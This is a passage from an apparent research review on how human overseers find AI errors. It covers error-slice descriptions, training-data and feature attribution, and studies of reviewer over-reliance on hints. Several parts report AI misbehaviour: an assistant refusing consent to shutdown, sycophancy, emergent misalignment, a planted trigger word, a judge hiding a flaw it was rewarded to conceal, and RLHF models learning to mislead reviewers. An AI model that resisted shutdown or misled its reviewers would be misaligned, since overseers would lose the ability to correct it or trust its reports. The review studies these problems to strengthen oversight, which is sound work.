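How well a description fitted the slice had almost no bearing on whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photos matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall. This is probably because the tools select for errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of giraffes in both sun and shade. A tool could still select 20 photos of giraffes in the shade, most of which the model missed, and a person looking at them would conclude that shade is the problem. Overseers should therefore test the model on new photos of shaded giraffes before acting on that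 conclusion.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Once a developer has a correct description, users could learn it as a hint about when to distrust the model. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents IntegrAI, a system that finds such regions, describes them in words and teaches them as rules, for example to ignore the AI on highways at night. The lessons made people 5.2% more accurate at spotting traffic lights in noisy images with a model's help. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the lessons had no effect, and showing people the recommendations without the lessons made them less accurate.

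Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason. One possibility was that the errors had no pattern worth teaching. To check this, they sorted questions by school subject or skill and computed two numbers for each group:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

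If a model makes 100 errors in total and gets 30 of 70 questions on fractions wrong, fractions have a coverage of 30% and an error ratio of 30/40 = 0.75. The researchers considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least a third of its questions wrong.

Such groups existed for GPT-3.5, where two health subjects accounted for 36.7% of its errors on health questions. But for the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill in a set of school mathematics problems qualified, and it covered 11.2% of the errors, so a user who knew about this weakness would have no warning of the other 89%. GPT-3.5 did so badly on the mathematics part of MMLU that every subject qualified, so a user would learn only to avoid using it for mathematics.

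Automatic methods recovered these known patterns unevenly. A judge model scored how well the generated descriptions matched them, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The simplest method, which prompts a language model with all the wrongly answered questions to find what they share, averaged 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the model and the questions. IntegrAI averaged 2.4 to 3.1. Descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important. The score measures recall, not precision.

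Mozannar and colleagues measured how many questions people answered correctly with the model's help. Someone may rightly distrust the model on a question and still not know the answer, so Stringham and colleagues measured whether people could predict when the model would be wrong. They reused IntegrAI's lessons on MMLU. After the lessons, 18 of 20 participants predicted better, and the average improvement was large. This result is more favorable to teaching than the earlier one, but the new measure may not fully explain the difference. The participants were also different, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They answered the same questions before and after the lessons, and there was no untaught comparison group, so some of the gain may come from practice.

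The lessons also made predictions worse in some subjects. Accuracy at predicting the model's failures rose from 13% to 87% on general facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. Each subject had only a few questions, so the exact figures mean little, but a rule about where a model fails can clearly mislead people about cases near the limits of that rule.

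### Which training examples

Training-data attribution asks which examples taught a model a given behaviour. The classic approach, the influence function, estimates what would happen if one training example counted slightly more. Let θ be the model's weights, L(z, θ) the loss on a training example z, and f(θ) the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of a bad answer. The influence of z on f is

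I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. From right to left, −∇L is the direction in which z pushes the weights, H⁻¹ accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data hold the weights in place, and ∇f converts the shift in weights into a change in f. With N training examples, adding another copy of z changes f by about I(z)/N, and removing z changes it by about −I(z)/N.

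In a model with a single weight, where ∇L = −3, H = 6 and ∇f = 4, the training example's influence is −4 × (1/6) × (−3) = 2. With 1,000 training examples, removing it would lower the log-probability of the bad answer by about 0.002.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found approximations that made influence functions feasible for models with up to 52 billion weights. In one example, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it enjoyed living and learning. For a small model, the most influential training passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with that answer. For the largest, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew has to leave its lonely computer, Hal, behind. This suggests that the largest model was imitating stories, although the researchers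 searched only a fraction of the training text. They also warn that influence functions, which estimate the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model, are a poor match for what happens when someone retrains a large network.

Each example's effect is also spread thinly over billions of weights, which makes its signal weak and noisy, according to *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025). Newer methods therefore often compare activations. *Concept Influence* (2026) shows that simple probes approximate influence functions aimed at a concept instead of a single output, and that the probes run more than ten times faster.

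Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced a real fault in this way. OLMo 2 7B, a model with published training data, had learned to comply with some harmful requests that it used to refuse. It did so when the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The change appeared during direct preference optimization (DPO), a stage of training that uses pairs of answers and teaches the model to favour the accepted answer over the rejected one. The researchers located the responsible pairs as follows:

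1. They took prompts on which the model refused before this stage and complied after it. They subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the compliant answer, and averaged the differences over all the prompts.
2. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one.
3. They ranked the pairs by how closely the second difference pointed in the same direction as the first.

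Most of the top pairs involved crude or explicit requests with detailed instructions, where the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. To test the ranking, the researchers changed the data and repeated the training. Removing the top 30,000 pairs cut harmful answers by 63%, and swapping their accepted and rejected answers instead cut harmful answers by 78%. The training pairs came from 20 language models, and leaving out pairs from the worst four cut harmful answers by 84%.

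This is strong evidence that the ranking found much of the cause, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the data. It doesn't show that each of the 30,000 pairs was at fault. When the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs they tried, a judge model and a gradient-based method did better than the probe, so the top of the probe's list isn't necessarily the best place to start reading. The probe's main advantage is its low cost. Once built, it ranked the whole dataset for about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the judge.

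### Behaviour that no small set of examples explains

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that the same method failed on a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. After DPO, the model gave up a correct answer under pressure from the user 32% of the time, up from 12%. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs didn't help. Hardly any of the pairs contained a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in.

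The cause was how the developers had made the pairs. In about half of them, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the accepted answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. The large model gives in 22.5 times as often as the tiny one, and OLMo picked up this difference from thousands of answers that each look harmless. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the accepted and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%. The fault therefore lay in the choice of source models rather than in individual answers. Goodfire's best result also came from removing sources, so a developer should probably check sources before ranking single examples.

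Rosser and Lee (2026) found that filtering often fails for broad habits too. They trained OLMo 3 on a small sample of its instruction data and studied seven habits, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. For nearly all of them, removing the 10% of examples that attribution methods identified as responsible reduced the habit no more than removing a random 10%. The clear exception was refusing harmful requests. Training on coding problems alone still produced every habit except refusal, though some were weaker. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of the habits as part of a general assistant character, which almost any training on assistant-style answers brings out.

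Their methods did work when the cause was concentrated. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model broadly misaligned, with 6,000 harmless ones, and removed the 6,000 that each method ranked highest:

| Method | Risky examples among those removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
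| Activation differences | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 97% | 0% |

Influence functions found slightly more of the risky examples than activation differences did, but retraining without the examples they flagged helped much less. Counting the planted examples a method finds therefore doesn't show how much retraining without its flagged examples will help.

Even a test with a planted cause can make an attribution method look better than it is. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a secret trigger word in a small model, then tested whether attribution could find the responsible training steps. Several methods scored more than four times better than chance, but they had mostly detected when the model was learning a lot. Ranking the steps by the size of their gradient, without any reference to the trigger, also scored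 more than four times better than chance, and in two of three training runs it matched or beat the best attribution method.

### Which internal features

The third kind of tool examines the model's internals. The probes in earlier sections, which read a model's confidence or a judge's internal trace of an error, require someone to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks a model's activations into many features, which are directions in the activations that often correspond to something a person can name. In 2025, OpenAI used one to find a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o by looking for features that were more active after a harmful round of training. However, a feature can become more active without affecting the model's behavior.

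Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore estimated each feature's effect on the answer. For a feature with direction d, the score at one token of the prompt is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d),

where a is the model's activations at that token, ā is their average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer. The second factor is how much more active the feature is than usual, and the first is how much a little more of it would raise the probability of the answer. If one feature is 5 units above average and each unit adds 0.2 to the log-probability, its score is 1. Another that is 10 units above average but adds only 0.01 per unit scores 0.1, although a comparison of activity alone would rank it first. The formula assumes that each unit has the same effect, which is a poor approximation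 when the effect levels off.

The researchers applied this to a model that had learned to give false health information and had become misaligned in other ways. They sampled 35 pairs of answers, each with a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, and subtracted the good answers' scores from the bad answers' scores. They did the same with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first in both comparisons. It responded most to heated political argument, and they named it "provocative".

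The researchers tested the top 100 features by steering, which means adding a feature to the model's activations, or subtracting it, as the model writes. Adding the provocative feature to a separate, well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. This shows that the feature can cause the behaviour, but not that it does so in the misaligned model. Subtracting features from the misaligned model is a better test of that, and subtracting many of the top 100 reduced the bad behaviour. Both adding and subtracting had the expected effect for more of the top 100 than of the 100 features whose activity changed most.

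The feature isn't the whole cause, however. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features were less active in misaligned models, and that restoring one of these could realign a model. Many of these features did little to misalign a normal model when suppressed, so a developer who tested only what makes a normal model misbehave would have overlooked them.

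Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, picked 126 features in four open-weight models because their descriptions sounded relevant. Only 25 of them caused misalignment when added. Randomly chosen features, tested as a control, almost never did. How much a feature's activity had changed during training didn't predict its effect. In one model, adding a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after harmful training, so steering a model this way can exaggerate a feature's normal role.

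They then combined the two kinds of attribution by searching a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features. Many were stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents didn't make the models coherently misaligned. But training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the documents made up to 10.4% of responses coherently misaligned, compared with 4% when the starting documents were random. So the themes matter, but nobody has shown that such documents created the features.

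Simple tools may also work as well as complex ones. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on interpretability research, notes that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of steering and concept detection.

### Choosing between the three

Each answer supports a different action and needs a different test:

| Answer | What an overseer can do | How it can mislead | Test |
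|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of input | Send such inputs to a human, or collect more training data for them | The slice shows mostly failures from a group the model handles normally | Measure accuracy on new inputs that fit the description |
| Training examples | Remove or relabel them, or drop their source | The examples resemble the behaviour but didn't teach it | Retrain, and compare with removing random examples |
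| Internal feature | Suppress it, or watch for it while the model runs | The feature can cause the behaviour but wasn't the cause here, or its name is wrong | Steer in both directions, and compare with random features |

Steering is quick, but retraining a large model to check every suspicion may cost too much. If the model is closed, only its developer can do either. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) presents explanation as the distinctive use of data attribution. That use suits a developer deciding what to change in the next model better than a reviewer with a deadline.

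For that reviewer, knowing which kinds of input the system often fails on is the most practical of the three. It requires no access to the model's internals, and the reviewer can use it to choose which runs to read first. But it doesn't locate the error within a run. A reviewer who learns that the hotel agent often fails on price lists with the currency in a footnote knows to check the currency, but still has to read the run to find the error at step 4.

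## How do hints change what human reviewers find?

The effect of a hint depends on the reviewer's response as well as the hint's accuracy, because reviewers may ignore a correct hint or believe a wrong one. Scores for the hints alone don't measure that response, so researchers also have to test hints on people.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, participants judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini. The researchers compared these judgments with the majority view of three trained fact-checkers. Some participants had help from an AI checker, which splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes relevant passages, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, used the most common verdict, and measured the checker's confidence as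 the share of valid runs that agreed with it.

The checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while a person working alone was right about 75.1%. But the checker was right only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, and people did better on those. A company would most want a person to check these sentences, but the AI's help is also least reliable on them.

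### Evidence or a verdict?

Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with no help, using a separate group of about 70 people for each. The table shows how often people in three of the groups judged the 280 hard sentences correctly:

| Help shown | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
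| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures. A caption in the paper gives 69.3% for people without help, but only 67.3% fits the breakdown.)

Verdicts with reasoning helped participants most when they were right and harmed their judgments most when they were wrong. The harm shows over-reliance, which means following a hint, or the absence of one, to a worse judgment than the reviewer would have reached alone. This happened even though participants saw warnings in several places on the screen that the AI could be wrong. The benefits and harms largely cancelled out, and the overall gain wasn't statistically significant. Search results with quotes were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy.

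One reason may be that a quote can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. The researchers sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the quotes were sound. The middle row therefore doesn't prove that people can resist misleading quotes.

Giving reviewers less help didn't always improve their accuracy. Reviewers who saw search results without selected quotes were 68.7% accurate, about the same as with no help. Another group saw one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", and scored 64.9%. They showed no over-reliance on the AI, but they also didn't benefit when it was right. They may have ignored the arguments because they had twice as much text to read as any other group.

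The best form of help probably depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose it is right with probability a and people react as they did in the table. Adding the reasoning and verdict then beats showing only the search results and quotes when

86a + 45(1 − a) > 79.3a + 64(1 − a),

which is true when a is above about 74%. People may react differently to easier sentences, so the threshold is only illustrative, but Jain and colleagues did find that some other forms of help overtook the quotes when the AI was more confident.

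The researchers in this experiment chose the suspicious sentence in advance, so participants didn't have to search for it. The results therefore apply to what a tool should show after it has flagged a possible error. In the hotel run from the first section, a hint in the most successful style would put "200 Swiss francs" from the price list next to "200 euros" from step 4 and let the reviewer draw the conclusion.

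### The benefit disappeared with practice

The researchers also tested whether people and the AI could do better together than either alone. They used the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 62% and the majority view of several people elsewhere. This combination was right 89.3% of the time when people had no help and 91.3% when they saw search results and quotes, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Practice may explain part of the last gain, because people from earlier rounds could join the group that saw quotes. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the combined figures are somewhat optimistic.

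In a later round, people from the same pool, now more experienced, judged 74.1% of the hard sentences correctly without help. Search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference. The fullest form of help, which added the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The AI hadn't changed, but people's own judgment had improved with practice, so following the AI was more likely to replace a correct judgment with a wrong one.

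People still over-relied on the AI's verdicts and reasoning even when the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for getting at least 80% right. All forms of help also made people slower. A developer who tests hints only once, on beginners, could therefore introduce a tool that makes experienced reviewers slower and less accurate.

### Highlights in code

Highlights are a simpler kind of hint because they mark a place without giving a reason. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested them on 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer had up to ten minutes for each of three small tasks and started from flawed code written by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. The code for one task had no highlights. In another, the highlights marked the tokens to which Codex had given the lowest probability, and in the third,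 they marked the tokens that programmers were most likely to change.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |

Highlighting likely edits made programmers significantly faster than highlighting improbable tokens did. Its advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting improbable tokens was no better than no highlights on any measure. Many improbable tokens were in correct code, such as the name of a new variable, for which a model has many good options. One programmer described these highlights as noise and ignored them.

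The likely edits were close to an answer key, because the researchers had six other programmers repair each piece of code and then highlighted whatever at least four of them had changed. The result shows what excellent hints could achieve, as do the lists that Xia and colleagues built around known bugs. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has repaired yet, and it would miss errors that programmers usually overlook.

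Good highlights might also draw attention away from the rest of the code. As a rough check, the study's averages imply that the likely edits covered about 23% of the tokens, and that programmers left about 87% of the other tokens alone whether or not they saw the highlights. So there is no sign that they edited the rest less, although this measures edits rather than errors found.

Missing code was a problem for both kinds of highlight. In one task, Codex's program added an unwanted zero to every result and also failed to handle a special case. The zero was the only likely edit highlighted, and deleting it was enough to pass all the tests. Eight of the 30 programmers submitted a program that passed but still lacked the special case. They were spread about evenly over the three conditions, so the highlights don't seem to have caused the oversight. However, those who had seen the likely edits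 submitted soonest, after 6.8 minutes on average compared with 7.5 without highlights.

Where code is missing, there is nothing to highlight, as with omissions in ordinary text. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest a mark in the margin near a likely omission, or faint text where the missing code should go. But a tool can do either only if it has detected the omission. Several programmers also said they took the absence of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct.

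### When reviewers report more faults

Hints can greatly increase the number of faults that reviewers report. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues studied how staff at their employer, Anoki, reviewed video ads made by the company's own AI system. An AI judge compared each scene with photos of the product and flagged differences, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers. Reviewers had to accept or reject every finding and could add their own.

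On 60 ads, the majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of the scenes when they could see the judge's findings. Two reviewers who later saw the same ads without the findings marked 26% on average. One of them had also taken part in the first round, and marked 57% of the scenes with the findings and 19% without them two weeks later.

Longer viewing doesn't explain the gap. A review took a median of 4.1 minutes with the findings and 2.9 minutes without, but reviewers without findings marked only 35% of scenes when they spent at least 4.1 minutes. Fatigue may explain some of it. Without findings, the reviewer who saw the ads both ways marked 25% of the scenes in the first 20 ads and 12% in the last 20, while the median time per ad fell from 4.4 to 1.5 minutes. With findings, the share of scenes marked stayed between 50% and 61%.

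The extra marks could be real faults that people had overlooked or false alarms that they had accepted. Reviewers accepted 75% of the findings about products. But on 120 other scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the judge's output, only 26 of the judge's 56 flags were correct, a precision of 0.46. Reviewers therefore seem to have accepted many false flags.

But precision also depends on how common faults are. On the 120 scenes, the judge flagged 90% of the faulty ones and 33% of the good ones. It flagged 70% of the scenes in the main review. If the two rates were the same there, the share of faulty scenes, d, satisfies

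0.90d + 0.33(1 − d) = 0.70,

so d is about 65%. The judge's precision would then be about 84%, and accepting 75% of its findings would be slightly too strict. If instead the main review had as few faulty scenes as the labelled set, 24%, most of the reviewers' marks would be wrong. Nobody labelled the scenes in the main review independently, so the study can't separate help from over-trust.

Some details suggest that the reviewers didn't simply follow the judges. They rejected 153 of 187 flags for mispronounced words. They also found most of the problems in the scripts themselves, whereas people who worked from CriticGPT's comments mostly filtered those comments. But only 12% of the product faults that the judge had flagged were marked by just one reviewer, compared with 90% of the unflagged ones. People may agree about a subtle fault once someone points it out, or they may all copy the same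 suggestion. Agreement between reviewers who have seen the same hints is therefore poor evidence that the hints are right.

### Faults that the hints leave out

When reviewers trust a tool, they may search less carefully in the areas it hasn't marked. Medical images are well suited to testing this because researchers can insert a tumour in a known place and choose whether to mark it.

*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested people without medical training, who searched mammograms (breast X-rays) after a short lesson on what to look for. Some images had red boxes that supposedly came from a computer system. Of the images with a mass, 60% had a box on the mass, 20% had a box somewhere else, and 20% had no box. A quarter of the images without a mass also had a box. Three experiments had 40 participants each.

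Participants missed the fewest masses when the box was in the right place. In the first experiment, they missed more when there was no box, and the most when the box was in the wrong place. Wrong boxes also led them to report masses that weren't there. Time pressure doesn't seem to be the reason, since participants in the second experiment had ten seconds per image and answered in less than two seconds on average.

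All participants knew that boxes could appear, so their results on images without a box don't show how they would have done without the system. According to Kunar and Watson, earlier experiments found that the system's mistakes made people miss more cancers than people who never had such a system.

A box might do harm simply by attracting the eye. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested this by replacing the box with a text message beside the mammogram. Participants still missed more cancers when the system failed to report one. The effect was smaller when messages appeared only for suspected cancers than when every image had one, including a false all-clear such as "Cancer Absent" on some images with cancer. Participants missed the fewest cancers overall when the system displayed "Cancer Present" for suspected cancers and nothing otherwise. This suggests that a tool for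 reviewing an agent's run should mark suspicious steps and leave the others unmarked.

Radiologists can also over-rely on boxes, though how much they do so varies widely. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes and, at least two weeks later, without them. Of the 120 X-rays that showed a lesion, 96 had a box on the lesion, and 24 had no box or a box in the wrong place.

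All three readers detected more of the correctly boxed lesions with the boxes than without. Two of them also did slightly better on the other 24 lesions. The third, who had five years of experience and was the fastest reader, did far worse on those. On the 12 X-rays that had a lesion but no box at all, this reader's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 16.7%. The published rates imply that the reader detected 16 more of the correctly boxed lesions but 14 fewer of the others. Because these changes nearly cancelled out, the reader's overall detection rate rose only from 79.2% to 80.8%.

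This reader's results show how a tool can cause over-reliance and still help on average. Let c be the share of faults that hints mark correctly, g the gain in the chance of detecting those faults, and l the loss for all other faults. The overall change in the reviewer's detection rate is

c × g − (1 − c) × l.

For this radiologist, g is 16/96, or about 0.17, and l is 14/24, or about 0.58. With c at 0.8, the net gain is less than 2 percentage points. If the radiologist had reacted the same way to boxes that marked 90% of the lesions, the gain would have been about 9 points. With boxes on only 60%, the net loss would have been about 13 points. These numbers describe one person, and l is estimated from only 24 X-rays. But the formula applies to any hint, and the loss is the same whether the tool missed the fault or a model left it out on purpose.

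More reassuringly, correct boxes didn't make the radiologists stop searching early. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists first looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with boxes than without, but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. However, the session with boxes always came first, so unfamiliarity with the task could account for some of the extra time. The main gaze analysis also left out X-rays with missing or misplaced boxes, where a narrower search would do the most harm.

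### Which warnings reduced the harm?

Kunar and Watson also tested whether warnings reduce over-reliance. In their first experiment, half of the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that the boxes could cause them to miss a cancer if used incorrectly. This mild warning made no detectable difference.

In the second experiment, one group read a much stronger warning that the boxes were often wrong and that they should ignore them. The comparison group read that the boxes were accurate and that they should use them. The warned group missed fewer cancers when a box was in the wrong place and reported fewer false ones, while correct boxes remained as helpful as before. They still couldn't ignore the boxes completely.

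The evidence that the strong warning reduced misses is weak, because the results were only about twice as likely if the warning made a difference as if it made none. No group received neutral instructions either, so any difference may have come from the praise making one group worse rather than the warning making the other better. In the third experiment, only 10% of the images contained a cancer, which is closer to the rate in real screening. The strong warning again reduced false alarms, but it did not reduce misses. Reviewers who rarely see a fault may therefore need more than a warning to keep them searching where there is no hint.

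### A trial with 106,000 women

Clinical results are much better than the laboratory experiments might suggest. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without AI. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women correctly received an all-clear, according to the medical reference site Epocrates.

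The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that didn't detect them. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that over-reliance on the AI caused more missed cancers overall.

The trial didn't test markers alone. According to Lund University, the AI's risk scores also determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, so some of the gain may have come from giving risky cases more attention. AI can help in this way even if radiologists never see its marks. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if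 neither radiologist had selected it. This did better than conventional reading. Jain and colleagues improved accuracy similarly, by choosing which sentences people should check.

A real system may also mark more of the cancers than the boxes in the laboratory did. By the formula above, a higher share of correct marks can turn a net loss into a gain. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the version of the AI used in the Swedish trial on Norwegian mammograms. That version gave the highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers. A high score also doesn't guarantee a mark in the right place. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, an AI model located 16 of 46 interval cancers correctly and marked the wrong place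 in another 11. Radiologists therefore get the least reliable help with the cancers they tend to overlook.

Training probably also matters. Radiologists know much better than students what a suspicious area looks like, so they should find it easier to reject a wrong mark. The fast reader in the study by Matsumoto and colleagues shows that expertise isn't always enough, but a trial averages over many readers. Matsumoto and colleagues also describe a larger eye-tracking study of mammography by Gommers and others, in which readers with AI support looked longer at the lesions, looked at less of the breast overall, and were more accurate. So a narrower search can still give better results on average.

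Laboratory studies overstate how well readers find cancer, because cancer is much rarer in real screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Expert readers there missed a much higher share of the cancers than six radiologists who later reviewed the same 100 cases in one session. Correct marks could therefore be more valuable in the clinic, because they point to cancers that tired or unsuspecting readers would miss, but failing to mark a cancer could also be more dangerous.

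The trial is encouraging for people who oversee AI agents, but only partly relevant to them. The radiologists had a well-tested system, a narrow task and images they could read in full. Judges that look for errors in long agent runs find far fewer of them, so their c is much lower. An overseer who trusts these judges as much as the fast radiologist trusted the boxes would probably do worse than with no judge at all.

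### Searching before seeing the hints

Letting reviewers search before they see the hints can limit over-reliance. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar found that people missed fewer cancers when the markers appeared after they had examined the mammogram than when the markers were there from the start. Patterson and Kunar describe this order as standard practice with older marking systems, where the radiologist reads the image, turns on the markers and then looks again. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on bad advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it.

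This is probably because the reviewer first searches the whole image without markers drawing their attention. Markers shown later can then add to what the reviewer has found. But the reviewer may still drop a correct finding because the tool didn't mark it, so it helps to record the first answer before the markers appear. Comparing the two answers would also show which faults the hints helped the reviewer find and which they led the reviewer to drop.

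This order suits a short answer or a single image better than a long run, because reading 200 steps without hints takes up most of the time the hints were supposed to save. The reviewer could more quickly write down what the result must get right before opening the hints. For the hotel booking, the list would include the number of guests, the price and the currency. The reviewer could then trace each of these through the run, even where the tool had marked nothing. Nobody seems to have tested this on agent runs, and the list would still miss any requirement the reviewer hadn't thought of.

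## Why might a hint mislead?

Suppose a judge model reads the hotel run from the first section and gives the reviewer one hint, that the draft at step 6 has no greeting. The hint is true, and the reviewer can confirm it in seconds. But it directs the reviewer to step 6 and doesn't mention the wrong currency at step 4.

The judge could have given this hint for three reasons. It may not have detected the currency mistake. Its training may have rewarded hints that people found convincing, and nobody can dispute that a greeting is missing. Or it may have detected the mistake and have an incentive to hide it, for instance because the same model wrote the email and is rewarded only if the reviewer approves it. The reviewer sees the same hint in each case, but the remedies differ. A judge that missed the mistake needs to be more capable, and one trained to be convincing needs a better reward. If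 the judge is hiding the mistake, developers can remove its incentive to do so or give another model an incentive to expose it.

### Errors the model has not detected

Ignorance is the explanation with the most evidence. Models give some wrong answers every time they are asked, the best judges overlook the first mistake in most long coding runs, and almost all the misses in OpenAI's confession tests came from confusion. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects long solutions to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on the errors. On some of its datasets, experts were better at finding flaws than the best models of early 2025.

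The code-review test by Yang and colleagues showed that newer models overlook less. But greater ability doesn't remove the other two causes, and it could make a misleading hint more convincing.

### Rewarding what looks right

Developers train many models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train CriticGPT, a reward model learns from people's ratings which outputs to reward. If raters can't tell a correct output from one that only looks correct, the training rewards both.

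*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how RLHF affects the people who check a model's work. One small model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. It was rewarded by either a reward model built for this task or a general one based on people's preferences between chatbots. Another small model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

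Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Neither group knew whether an output was produced before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
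| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems can't explain the rise. In the first row, reviewers ended up choosing the wrong one of two answers more than half the time.

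The training also made errors harder to locate. In one example, both versions of a program were wrong. The version written before training had its fault in a separate, clearly named function, where reviewers could easily find it. The version written after training used nested loops that were hard to follow. It passed every test the reviewers wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set, while the earlier version passed 58.3%.

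Later work weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the text that the questions were about. The model in training was given only the beginning, which didn't contain the answer in 86% to 88% of cases, so it had little chance to learn to answer correctly and learned to be persuasive instead. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They didn't repeat the study with human reviewers or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

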